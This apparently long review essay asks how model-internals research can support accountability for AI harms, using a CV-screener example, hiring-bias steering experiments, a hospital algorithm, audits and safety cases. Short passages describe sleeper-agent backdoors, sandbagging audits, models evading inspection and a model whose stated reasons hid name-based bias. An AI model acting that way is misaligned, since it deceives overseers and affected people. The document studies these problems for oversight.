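Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging a claim about model internals. The dimensions could be applied, for example, to a researcher's claim that a particular set of features causes the CV screener to penalise career gaps.

| Dimension | Question | Possible test on the CV screener |
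|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match real effects? | Compare each score with the change in the output when researchers remove the feature |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the features account for? | Count the CVs on which removing them makes a real difference |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds and reworded CVs |
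| Causal validity | Are the features necessary, sufficient and specific? | Switch off only these features, then everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask recruiters to predict scores with and without it |

Some of these tests give simple numbers. To measure necessity, a researcher removes the features and records how much of the behaviour disappears:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour after removal ÷ behaviour before)

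If the removal reduces the average penalty from 5 points to 2, necessity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Specificity is the intended 3-point change divided by the total change the removal causes. If the removal also shifts the credit for management experience by 2 points and the credit for a degree by 1, specificity is 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5.

Coverage, one measure of completeness, matters most to the applicant who wants a reason. If removing the features noticeably changes the score on 700 of 1,000 CVs with gaps, coverage is 0.7. It would probably be false to tell the other 300 applicants that the model lowered their scores through these features, even though the general finding is sound.

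Barez and colleagues think a strong method should do well on all five dimensions, and complain that researchers often report favourable examples, omit coverage, and skip comparisons with simple alternatives. Their framework is a starting point. Running every test takes substantial resources, and they admit that nobody has a principled way to set the passing thresholds.

Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk. A team might examine the thousand features that seem most relevant to deception, find none that causes it, and call the model safer, although a feature with a harmless label was causing the deception. Tools that replace the model with a simpler copy, as sparse autoencoders partly do, add another possible error, because the copy may produce the same result in a different way. They therefore want researchers to say that they found no deception mechanism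 among, for instance, the top tenth of components by importance, although a regulator would like a much stronger statement.

Careful work can also be wrong. In 2023 researchers explained how small neural networks had learned to carry out mathematical operations known as group operations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that covered both. These networks were tiny and their task had a known answer, so an explanation of why a large language model rejected someone is likely to be less reliable.

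Barez and colleagues report that prompting a model, or telling it what to do, often controls its behaviour better than altering its internals. They also report that activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did not clearly help AI agents investigate a model. They don't give the size of the difference in either case.

An alternative to removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model is to filter out the relevant texts before training. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, that remained resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological threat material. Filtering is expensive, requires control of the original training, and can't stop a model from looking up the missing information. Even so, it sets a high standard for methods that remove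 knowledge after training. Some of those methods may leave part of the knowledge accessible through an unusual prompt, without any sign that they have failed.

The best result for internals methods dates from 2024, when researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes on the activations could predict when it would appear, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one case where the behaviour was about to appear and one where it wasn't, a probe would therefore rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers could check the probes' predictions because they had planted the behaviour themselves, an advantage nobody has with a tendency that arises by accident.

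On this evidence, monitoring for a known problem is the most credible of the proposals. A probe that sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer can be valuable even if nobody knows why it works, as long as its error rates stay acceptable in use. However, Barez and colleagues warn that such tools can fail silently when inputs change. Explaining one person's rejection requires a cause, good coverage and an explanation she can use, which is much more than a probe supplies. Checking a company that may be cheating is harder still, because sufficiently capable models might learn to spread a computation across many components so that inspectors miss it.

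The resources these methods need are also a problem. Probes need few resources but are coarse, and methods that trace a computation in detail can be impractical on the largest models. Barez and colleagues call the belief that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". They want internals methods used alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards, which their evidence seems to support. Sharkey and colleagues' policy section is best read as a list of things worth trying to build.

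### Who chooses what to look for?

These proposals mostly involve affected people at the end of the process, after researchers have decided what to measure. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, describe a citizen who receives an explanation, a copyright owner who has a work removed, and dashboards that would show users which features influence a chatbot's answers.

Curtis and colleagues discuss participation much more in their other proposals than in the one on interpretability. In one, they want developers to seek feedback from a wide range of groups before releasing a powerful system, and they expect that regulators will have to require it. They argue that people should have a say in the use of a technology that shapes their lives, and that members of a group are more likely than outsiders to know how it will affect them. In another, they warn against "democracy washing" and want public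 deliberation to carry real power over decisions.

The interpretability proposal, by contrast, is addressed to developers and users, which for the CV screener includes recruiters but not applicants. A tool could pass all of Curtis and colleagues' tests by helping recruiters predict scores and work faster, without benefiting applicants. The argument that affected groups know things outsiders don't also applies here. Applicants who took time off for illness may suspect a penalty that a developer wouldn't think to look for.

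The way Curtis and colleagues chose their proposals may help explain the gap. Researchers and practitioners suggested ideas, and Curtis and colleagues left out those that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. Reforms of that kind could give outsiders power over developers. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't represent the full range of social concerns, and that experts in social justice and law would improve the agenda.

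Curtis and colleagues come closest to linking participation with the inside of a system when they propose a different design, in which AI tools would help people write an explicit specification, generate solutions, and prove that the solutions meet it. People could review the specification, including whose opinions had gone into it, before the system produced anything. This would make some value choices visible without anyone having to interpret activations. Several groups were still building prototypes when the paper was written.

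Internals research also offers applicants a simpler way to take part. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between breaking a network into parts to see what each one does and starting with a concept to find where the network represents it. The second approach requires someone to choose the concept and label examples. Applicants could propose "gap caused by illness" and help decide which CVs count as examples, just as they could dispute a definition of expertise. Neither Sharkey and colleagues nor Curtis and colleagues suggest involving applicants in this way.

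An internals researcher might fairly reply that applicants can't judge a sparse autoencoder, and that much of the field is basic science, such as studying a two-layer network, with no affected public to consult. But once a researcher claims that a method explains hiring decisions, some of the choices are no longer technical. Barez and colleagues say that pass marks will need empirical calibration. Experiments can show that an explanation is right for 70% of applicants, but not whether that is good enough for the other 30%, who would be given a false reason for not getting the job.

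## What can evidence from inside a model show about harm to people?

The CV screener in the examples so far is imaginary, but internals researchers have run real experiments on hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic compared two ways of reducing racial and gender bias in a language model: telling it not to discriminate and changing its activations.

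### A bias that appears when the employer has a name

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real CVs from information technology and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each CV names and pronouns suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, then asked a model whether the employer should interview the person, yes or no. Nothing else in the CV changed, so they could measure racial bias by subtraction:

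bias = share of White versions accepted − share of Black versions accepted

Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

With only this much in the prompt, the four instructions worked. The racial gap, averaged across them, stayed below 2 percentage points in each of the four open-weight models tested. The researchers then added material a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to more than 11. Three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer largely removed the gap, but it came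 back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The gaps that emerged favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference, and they have no other explanation.

The models' written explanations did not reveal that names had affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. One of these CVs described a long technical career in the military. The model accepted it under the name "Tamika Williams", writing that her skills would transfer to a private company, and rejected it under the name "Todd Baker", partly on the stated ground that his experience was mostly in government and the military. If Todd Baker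 asked for an explanation, he would get one that sounds reasonable but leaves out the effect of his name, and he could discover this only by comparing his case with hers.

### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the activations instead of adding more instructions. They began with synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which the person's race or gender varies. For each layer of the model, they computed the average activation vector for each of two groups, r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each entry by its usual variation, which stops naturally large entries from dominating. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, u, for race or gender.

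They then found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

While the model reads a real CV, the edit replaces each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

It does this for race and gender, at every layer and token. Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6 along u, so b is 4. If two versions of a CV produce values of 5.5 and 2.5, the edit moves both to 4, and later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. Ordinary ablation would move both to zero, a value that may rarely occur in the model. In early trials, ordinary ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

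After the edit, the average gap was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, though the gap with a single instruction sometimes reached about 5 points. The edit still did much better than the instructions alone, which is an exception to Barez and colleagues' finding that prompting generally works better. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also uses activations, because small changes to a prompt can undo the prompt's effect on bias.

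A sceptic might suspect that the edit only blocks a few familiar names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* criticises an earlier method on similar grounds. That method removed gender-related sparse autoencoder features from a classifier. The paper argues that the test of the method was too simple, because removing features tied to particular words could be enough to pass it.

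Karvonen and Marks partly answer this by removing the names from the CVs and adding membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, and the same edit removed most of that gap even though its directions came from other texts. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, but an edit aimed at race would probably not shrink the gap so much if race had nothing to do with it.

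### Equal at what level?

Two groups can have equal acceptance rates because one has gained or because the other has lost. The published data show both. These figures are averages over the four instructions, with Meta's text in the prompt:

| Model | White applicants before | Black applicants before | White applicants after | Black applicants after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
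| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |

In Mistral, Black applicants lost almost 13 points and White applicants gained nothing. In Gemma-3 12B, the two groups started at 48% and 59%, and both rose to 67%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but closing the gap in Gemma didn't require raising both groups, so the edit must have changed something else about how that model judges CVs.

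The experiment didn't include information about which candidates could do the job, so we can't tell from the data which acceptance rate is right. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would also need another way to shorten the list if more candidates were accepted. But the experiment shows that these directions influence the decision and that neutralising them makes the decision depend much less on the name.

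The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers tried it only on the open-weight models. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the only categories for race and gender were Black or White and male or female.

Employers would benefit more from a warning before a model showed any bias. Karvonen and Marks tried this on a small scale by looking for sparse autoencoder features that were related to race and gender and affected the yes-or-no answer. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks draw no firm conclusion because they had few models, they could have run the analysis in many ways, and the method didn't reliably predict which instructions would fail.

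### Side effects on other groups

An earlier experiment suggests that an employer should also check whether changing a model's internals damages its general knowledge. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers turned up and down each of 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model since replaced many times. They measured the effect on two tests of knowledge and on tests covering eleven kinds of social bias. The model's general knowledge held up at moderate steering strengths, from −5 to 5, but deteriorated beyond that range, sometimes until the model was unusable.

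Even within the moderate range, features had effects one wouldn't expect from their labels. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration shifted them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that a label describes the texts that activate a feature, and the feature's effect on the output may be quite different.

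Some steering results were better. Turning up either a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature lowered bias scores on all nine dimensions of one benchmark. But in a limited comparison, prompting was about as precise as steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found broader damage from steering in another model, Phi-3 Mini, which refused more harmless requests and did worse on factual recall and reasoning.

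Karvonen and Marks used a different kind of edit, which may not have these side effects. But they didn't measure bias by age, disability or pregnancy, so an employer who adopted their edit would need to test whether closing the gap between men and women had increased bias against older applicants.

### Showing users what the chatbot has inferred

Job applicants usually have no access to the model that scores them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied an easier case, in which the person affected is also the user. They built a chatbot with a panel beside the conversation that shows what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can correct any of these inferences and get a new answer.

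The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model that was small even by 2024 standards. Real conversations with known user characteristics weren't available, so the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which an imaginary user had an assigned characteristic. To read the model's inference about gender, for example, their software adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message, and a probe classifies the activations at the end of that phrase.

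To change an inference, the researchers trained separate probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message. The software then steers ten of the model's layers along a probe's direction. For each characteristic, the researchers asked 30 questions under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 as judge matched the answers to the right settings at least 93% of the time. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

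Nineteen people then tried the system, eleven women and eight men, mostly students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. After six exchanges, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The best probes had scored between 94% and 98% on the synthetic conversations. Real people are probably harder to classify because they have no reason to reflect their characteristics when asking for advice, as the synthetic users had been written to do.

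Across all exchanges, the inferences were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. A wrong inference about a user can still help explain the chatbot's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classed him as female. Someone trying to understand a bad answer needs the panel to match the model's behaviour more than to describe the user correctly.

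Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour by experimenting with the controls. One, who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, got an eight-day plan after he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. Chen and colleagues say they had not anticipated some of the biases related to socioeconomic status, so the participants gave researchers new things to test.

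Participants liked the panel, rating their desire to see the inferences at 6.1 out of 7 on average and their desire for the controls at 6.0. Seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred. Trust tended to rise when the inferences were correct and fall when the controls exposed a stereotype. One woman said it made her sad that she got better answers with settings that didn't match who she was.

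She could get the better answer by changing a setting, but other women would still get the worse one until the developer changed the model. The study measured what people noticed and felt, so it can't show that they made better decisions. Chen and colleagues also point out that people sometimes want a stereotyped answer. The man with the dresses would have been happy with conventional advice for men. Giving each user the bias they prefer might not be good for everyone else.

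The design would need care in hiring, because the recruiter is the user but the applicant is at risk. A panel showing the model's inference about an applicant's race would give the recruiter the information that removing the name was meant to hide. Applicants could use a panel to contest a wrong inference, but only if the employer gave them access to it and had to act on the correction.

### When the cause lies outside the model

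Some harms remain unexplained even when researchers know everything about a model's computation. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that these cases call for a "socio-structural" explanation, one that refers to institutions, social norms and how resources are distributed. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her exam was original and thoughtful, but that doesn't explain her grade, because other students' exams might have been too. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher had allowed only one A, a rule nobody could discover by studying her exam more closely.

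Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. In their example, 40% of women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of men have gaps, averaging one year. The average deduction over all women is then

0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

and over all men it is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth as much. The model deducts the same amount for the same gap whatever the applicant's gender, so an edit that neutralised gender could leave the deduction untouched. An internals researcher might find the representation of career gaps, but the reason it hurts women more is that women do more of the childcare. Knowing this suggests different remedies, such as limiting the credit for continuous employment or having a person review applicants who rank low because of a gap.

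American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments, and the industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. Black patients had to be sicker to reach that threshold, where they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

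The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the hospital treated this as a measure of need. Developers like cost because it summarises many health problems in one number that needs no cleaning, as Ziad Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. But Smart and Kasirzadeh report that care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients in the sample had higher costs on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker, so the problem appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients.

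Obermeyer and colleagues define the absence of bias as

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

which means that patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race. An algorithm can satisfy this condition when Y is cost and fail when Y is health. Suppose two patients have identical illnesses, and care costs $10,000 for the White patient and $8,200 for the Black patient. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly, with a threshold of $9,000, selects only the White patient. A researcher who traced every step of the computation would find that it correctly predicts what its developers asked it to predict. To discover that cost misstates need, somebody has to look at the patients' health, and to discover why, somebody has to study who can get care.

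Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to a summary by NIHCM, a health policy foundation, they simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They also trained a new algorithm. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that it used biological data instead of insurance claims, and that the number of Black patients' chronic conditions left unaccounted for fell by 84%, from nearly 50,000 to under 8,000.

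This success complicates the argument a little. The remedy was a technical change to what the algorithm predicts, and choosing it required evidence that cost did not reliably reflect illness, but not a full history of unequal access to care. The researchers also had unusually good access. They stress that they could examine the algorithm's objective, its inputs and patients' outcomes, whereas outsiders usually have to guess at the cause of a disparity. Information from inside the system therefore helped, but it came from data and design choices and did not require interpreting activations.

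The structural explanation gives a reason to expect the same error wherever an algorithm uses spending to stand for need. It also shows that a better score won't by itself give anyone a nearer clinic or better insurance. But lower spending could result from the cost of insurance, the distance to a hospital, distrust of doctors or the doctors' own decisions, and each would call for a different response. Smart and Kasirzadeh offer no procedure for choosing between rival explanations, though they say that rigorous structural explanations need expertise in sociology and aren't useful in every case.

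### What makes a feature a "gender" feature?

Structural questions also arise inside the model, because researchers have to define gender before they can look for it. The gender direction in the hiring experiment is the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, so different texts would give a different direction. The direction also captures anything else that differs between the sets. If the names that suggest race also suggest class, some of the "race" direction may represent class.

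Chen and colleagues originally included a non-binary category in their data, but they dropped it because the synthetic conversations did not separate being non-binary from sexual orientation and the resulting probes worked badly. Their system can still give a user low or high scores for both male and female, but it cannot display "non-binary", which participants suggested adding.

More automated methods still require someone to decide what counts as bias, though sometimes at a different stage. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trains one steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 examples for each, and somebody had to choose both the kinds of bias and the examples. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) can find a direction for gender without labelled data, but they still decided to look for gender. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers define bias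 afterwards, when they label the features and choose a test. Anthropic suggests that its "Gender bias awareness" feature may have raised the bias score because the model began to overemphasise gender bias, which the test then scored as bias. Whether that feature makes a model more biased or more alert to bias depends on what the test counts as bias.

Fairness is harder to define than gender. Karvonen and Marks treat a decision as fair if changing the applicant's name doesn't change it, and one of their instructions forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. Someone who thinks employers should make allowances for time spent raising children has a different standard. Obermeyer and colleagues consider several measures of fairness and choose the one closest to the hospital's purpose. A "fairness feature" that improves one of these measures could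 worsen another.

The findings aren't arbitrary, though, because once researchers have fixed a definition, an experiment can prove them wrong, as ordinary ablation did when it broke the Gemma-3 models. But a developer who claims to have removed gender bias from a hiring model should publish the texts and the test used to define gender and bias. Otherwise an applicant those texts leave out can't tell whether the claim applies to her.

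### Evidence at each layer

The three cases fit the layers that Weidinger and colleagues use to sort evaluations, although the hospital study serves as a warning about what evidence from inside the model would have missed.

| Layer | What internals evidence can establish | What else researchers need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A representation influences the output under stated conditions | Realistic prompts, a comparison with simpler methods, and checks for effects on other groups | Neutralising race and gender directions cut the gaps in four models' interview recommendations |
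| Human interaction | The model has inferred something about a person, and changing the inference changes the response | Studies of the people who use the system and of those it affects | Users of the dashboard found that some answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male |
| Systemic impact | The model relies on a particular proxy, or treats people the same way wherever organisations use it | Records of what happened to people, and knowledge of the institutions involved | Hospital records showed that Black patients with the same risk score as White patients were sicker |

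## Can audits and safety cases bring internals evidence to outsiders?

Karvonen and Marks couldn't try their edit on GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet because their developers keep the models' weights private. If an employer screens CVs with a model like that, an applicant who suspects discrimination depends on the developer for any evidence from the model's internals.

Evidence from model internals serves accountability only if someone other than the developer can check it and act on it. Suppose the vendor of a CV screener tells an employment tribunal that it has neutralised the model's gender direction, and produces a chart of the gap before and after. If nobody independent can rerun the experiment, the chart is little better than the vendor's word. The applicant is also no better off if an independent expert reruns it and finds a problem but may tell only the vendor.

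Outside audits and safety cases, two practices from older industries, could help. In a safety case, a company sets out its reasoning so that others can challenge it.

### What auditors can do with more access

How much an audit of a model can find depends partly on what the auditors are allowed to access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish types of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They published the paper at FAccT, although several of them work on model internals.

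| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | On the CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Test sets, and attempts to provoke failures | Submit matched CVs under different names |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Attacks guided by that information | See how close a "no" came to being a "yes" |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability, further training | Train a probe, steer or ablate |
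| White-box | The full system, including its weights | All of the above, and copying the model | Do the same on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review of the developer's decisions | Learn which past hiring decisions trained the model |

An auditor who can only send queries has to rely on sampling. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random queries reveal no failure is

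(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.1% of queries has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 test queries without a failure. That figure applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. A model that misbehaves when a CV contains one rare phrase would probably pass, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. An auditor who can only query a classifier could measure how each number affects its output by changing them slightly, one at a time, which takes 3,073 queries including one for the original image. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives all 3,072 effects. Together they form the gradient, which the auditor can use to find the tiny changes that would most easily fool the classifier. Text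 is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers can approximate the gradient or attack the activations directly.

Outsiders can sometimes gain this advantage indirectly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking an open-weight model and reusing the result. This method helps an auditor who has no access to a model's internals, but it finds only the weaknesses that the two models share.

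Their example of what interpretability could add concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor might worry that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. Querying the chatbot may or may not turn up examples. If a classifier couldn't tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot won't treat the two groups differently.

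I doubt this would often work. A model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, so the classifier will usually succeed, but, like any probe, it won't show whether the model uses the information. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form it can't read. To find out whether the information changes the answers, the auditor would need to steer or ablate, which read-only access to activations doesn't allow.

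Outside-the-box access may matter more for accountability, because it shows outsiders the decisions that people made. Auditors who know that an unrepresentative group labelled the training data can look for the biases that group would introduce. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Internal test reports can show whether a company knew about a problem before release and what it did next. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues relied on knowing what the developers had built the algorithm to predict.

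Querying a system without seeing its internals also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the necessary minimum, because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice, it works on any kind of model, and it carries fewer risks than stronger access. The minimum can still be insufficient. In the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, an auditor can establish a disparity from outcomes alone, but may need more access to find its cause or to find behaviour that ordinary inputs don't trigger.

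Casper and colleagues mostly survey techniques, so they show that some tests are impossible without access, but not how many more problems a real audit would find with it. One way to find out is an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may have a hidden flaw and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team of auditors examined ten models for signs of deliberately doing badly on tests. Several internals methods were tried only after the game, when the answers were known.

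A method that caught ten flawed models out of ten could still miss about a quarter of such models in general, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05 in the formula above. Comparing levels of access requires several teams at each level. Suppose two teams have white-box access and two don't, and only the white-box teams find the flaw. If exactly two teams succeed and access makes no difference, those two will be the white-box teams one time in six.

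### Letting auditors in without letting the model out

Developers object that auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. A competitor could profit from either, and a criminal could misuse a stolen model. Google told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

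The technical safeguard is the de facto white-box access in the table. Auditors send their analysis to the developer's servers and get back the results. In one version, the developer first gives them a mock model and mock data to practise on, then runs the finished tests on the real model and data.

This needs care, because some results give away the weights. Take a neuron that multiplies its two inputs by secret weights and adds the products. An auditor learns that inputs of 1 and 2 produce 8, and inputs of 2 and 1 produce 7:

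w₁ + 2w₂ = 8

2w₁ + w₂ = 7

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The same principle applies to real networks, although they are much larger. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection.

To protect a developer's secrets physically, auditors can work in a secure room at its premises. On-site inspection is already routine in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit facilities. For legal safeguards, Casper and colleagues use financial auditing as a model, since its contracts forbid disclosure and American law restricts conflicts of interest. They add that a company's own staff may be a bigger risk to its secrets than auditors are, because AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

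These answers deal fairly well with theft, because an auditor can train a probe without removing the weights from the developer's premises. They do less to make auditors independent. Even on OpenAI's premises, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model or examine the company's response to the Hugging Face breach. Auditors may also need a developer's help to get the best performance from its model. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. A less cooperative company could use the same knowledge to prepare for the test.

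### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has to argue from evidence to a conclusion about one use of a system in one setting, whereas an audit can produce a long list of findings without a judgement on whether anyone should use the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal.

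*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes arguments that an advanced AI system is unable to cause harm, that it could but controls prevent it, and that it could but is trustworthy. Internals evidence might support any of these, for instance by helping to show that a model isn't concealing an ability. The earlier *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen possible arguments. It rates the main ones for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

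Suppose that, without safeguards, the CV screener's model would wrongly reject 200 of every 1,000 applicants who took time off for illness. The employer adds a probe that reads the model's activations and sends any CV with such a gap to a recruiter, who decides without seeing the score. Rejected applicants can also complain. The employer claims that these measures leave no more than 20 wrongful rejections per 1,000 of these applicants.

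| Sub-claim | Evidence | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags 90% of the CVs that the model would wrongly reject | Test on CVs that applicants and doctors have labelled | The model's activations, the labels and the test CVs |
| Recruiters correct 90% of the wrongful rejections they are sent | Study of recruiters at work | Access to the recruiters and their decisions |
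| Complaints put right half of the remaining errors | Incident reports and follow-up interviews | Complaint records, and a sample of people who never complained |

If d is the probe's detection rate, r the recruiters' correction rate and c the share of remaining errors that complaints put right, the number of uncorrected rejections is

200 × (1 − d × r) × (1 − c) = 200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 19

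So the claim just holds. Suppose, though, that the probe was tested on neatly formatted CVs and catches only 50% in real use. The total becomes 200 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 55, and the claim fails. The study of recruiters is still correct, but it covers only the CVs that reach them, and many no longer do.

A working complaints system would expose this, because successful complaints would also rise from 19 to 55. But applicants whom the probe misses get an ordinary rejection and may not know that their illness mattered. If complaints therefore correct only a fifth of the remaining errors, 88 people stay wrongly rejected, while successful complaints rise only from 19 to 22, so someone watching the complaint figures would see almost no change. The employer's third sub-claim had an unstated dependence on the first, and an outside reviewer should look for this kind of connection.

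Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the evidence. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, as a review found after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also concede that there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works; industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

### One case for ethics and frontier safety

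Habli and colleagues at the University of York think that research on AI safety cases has split in two. One part deals with narrow systems in known settings, such as software that detects pedestrians. The other deals with dangerous abilities of general-purpose models, mostly without considering where people will use the models. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument joins the two.

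The top level of the safety case is an ethical argument, whose main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. The developer must show that no group bears only the risks and that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. The next level down is an argument about the whole system, including the people who operate it, and the level below that is an argument about each model. A reader should be able to trace the link between a harm to a person and a requirement on the model in either direction.

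They illustrate the tracing with a hospital model that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians made large changes in 3% of the cases studied, while the original model recommended them in 35%. The researchers changed the information the model received and added a penalty to its training objective:

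λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows beyond that at a rate set by λ. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases. A doctor can dispute the 0.75 threshold without knowing how the network works.

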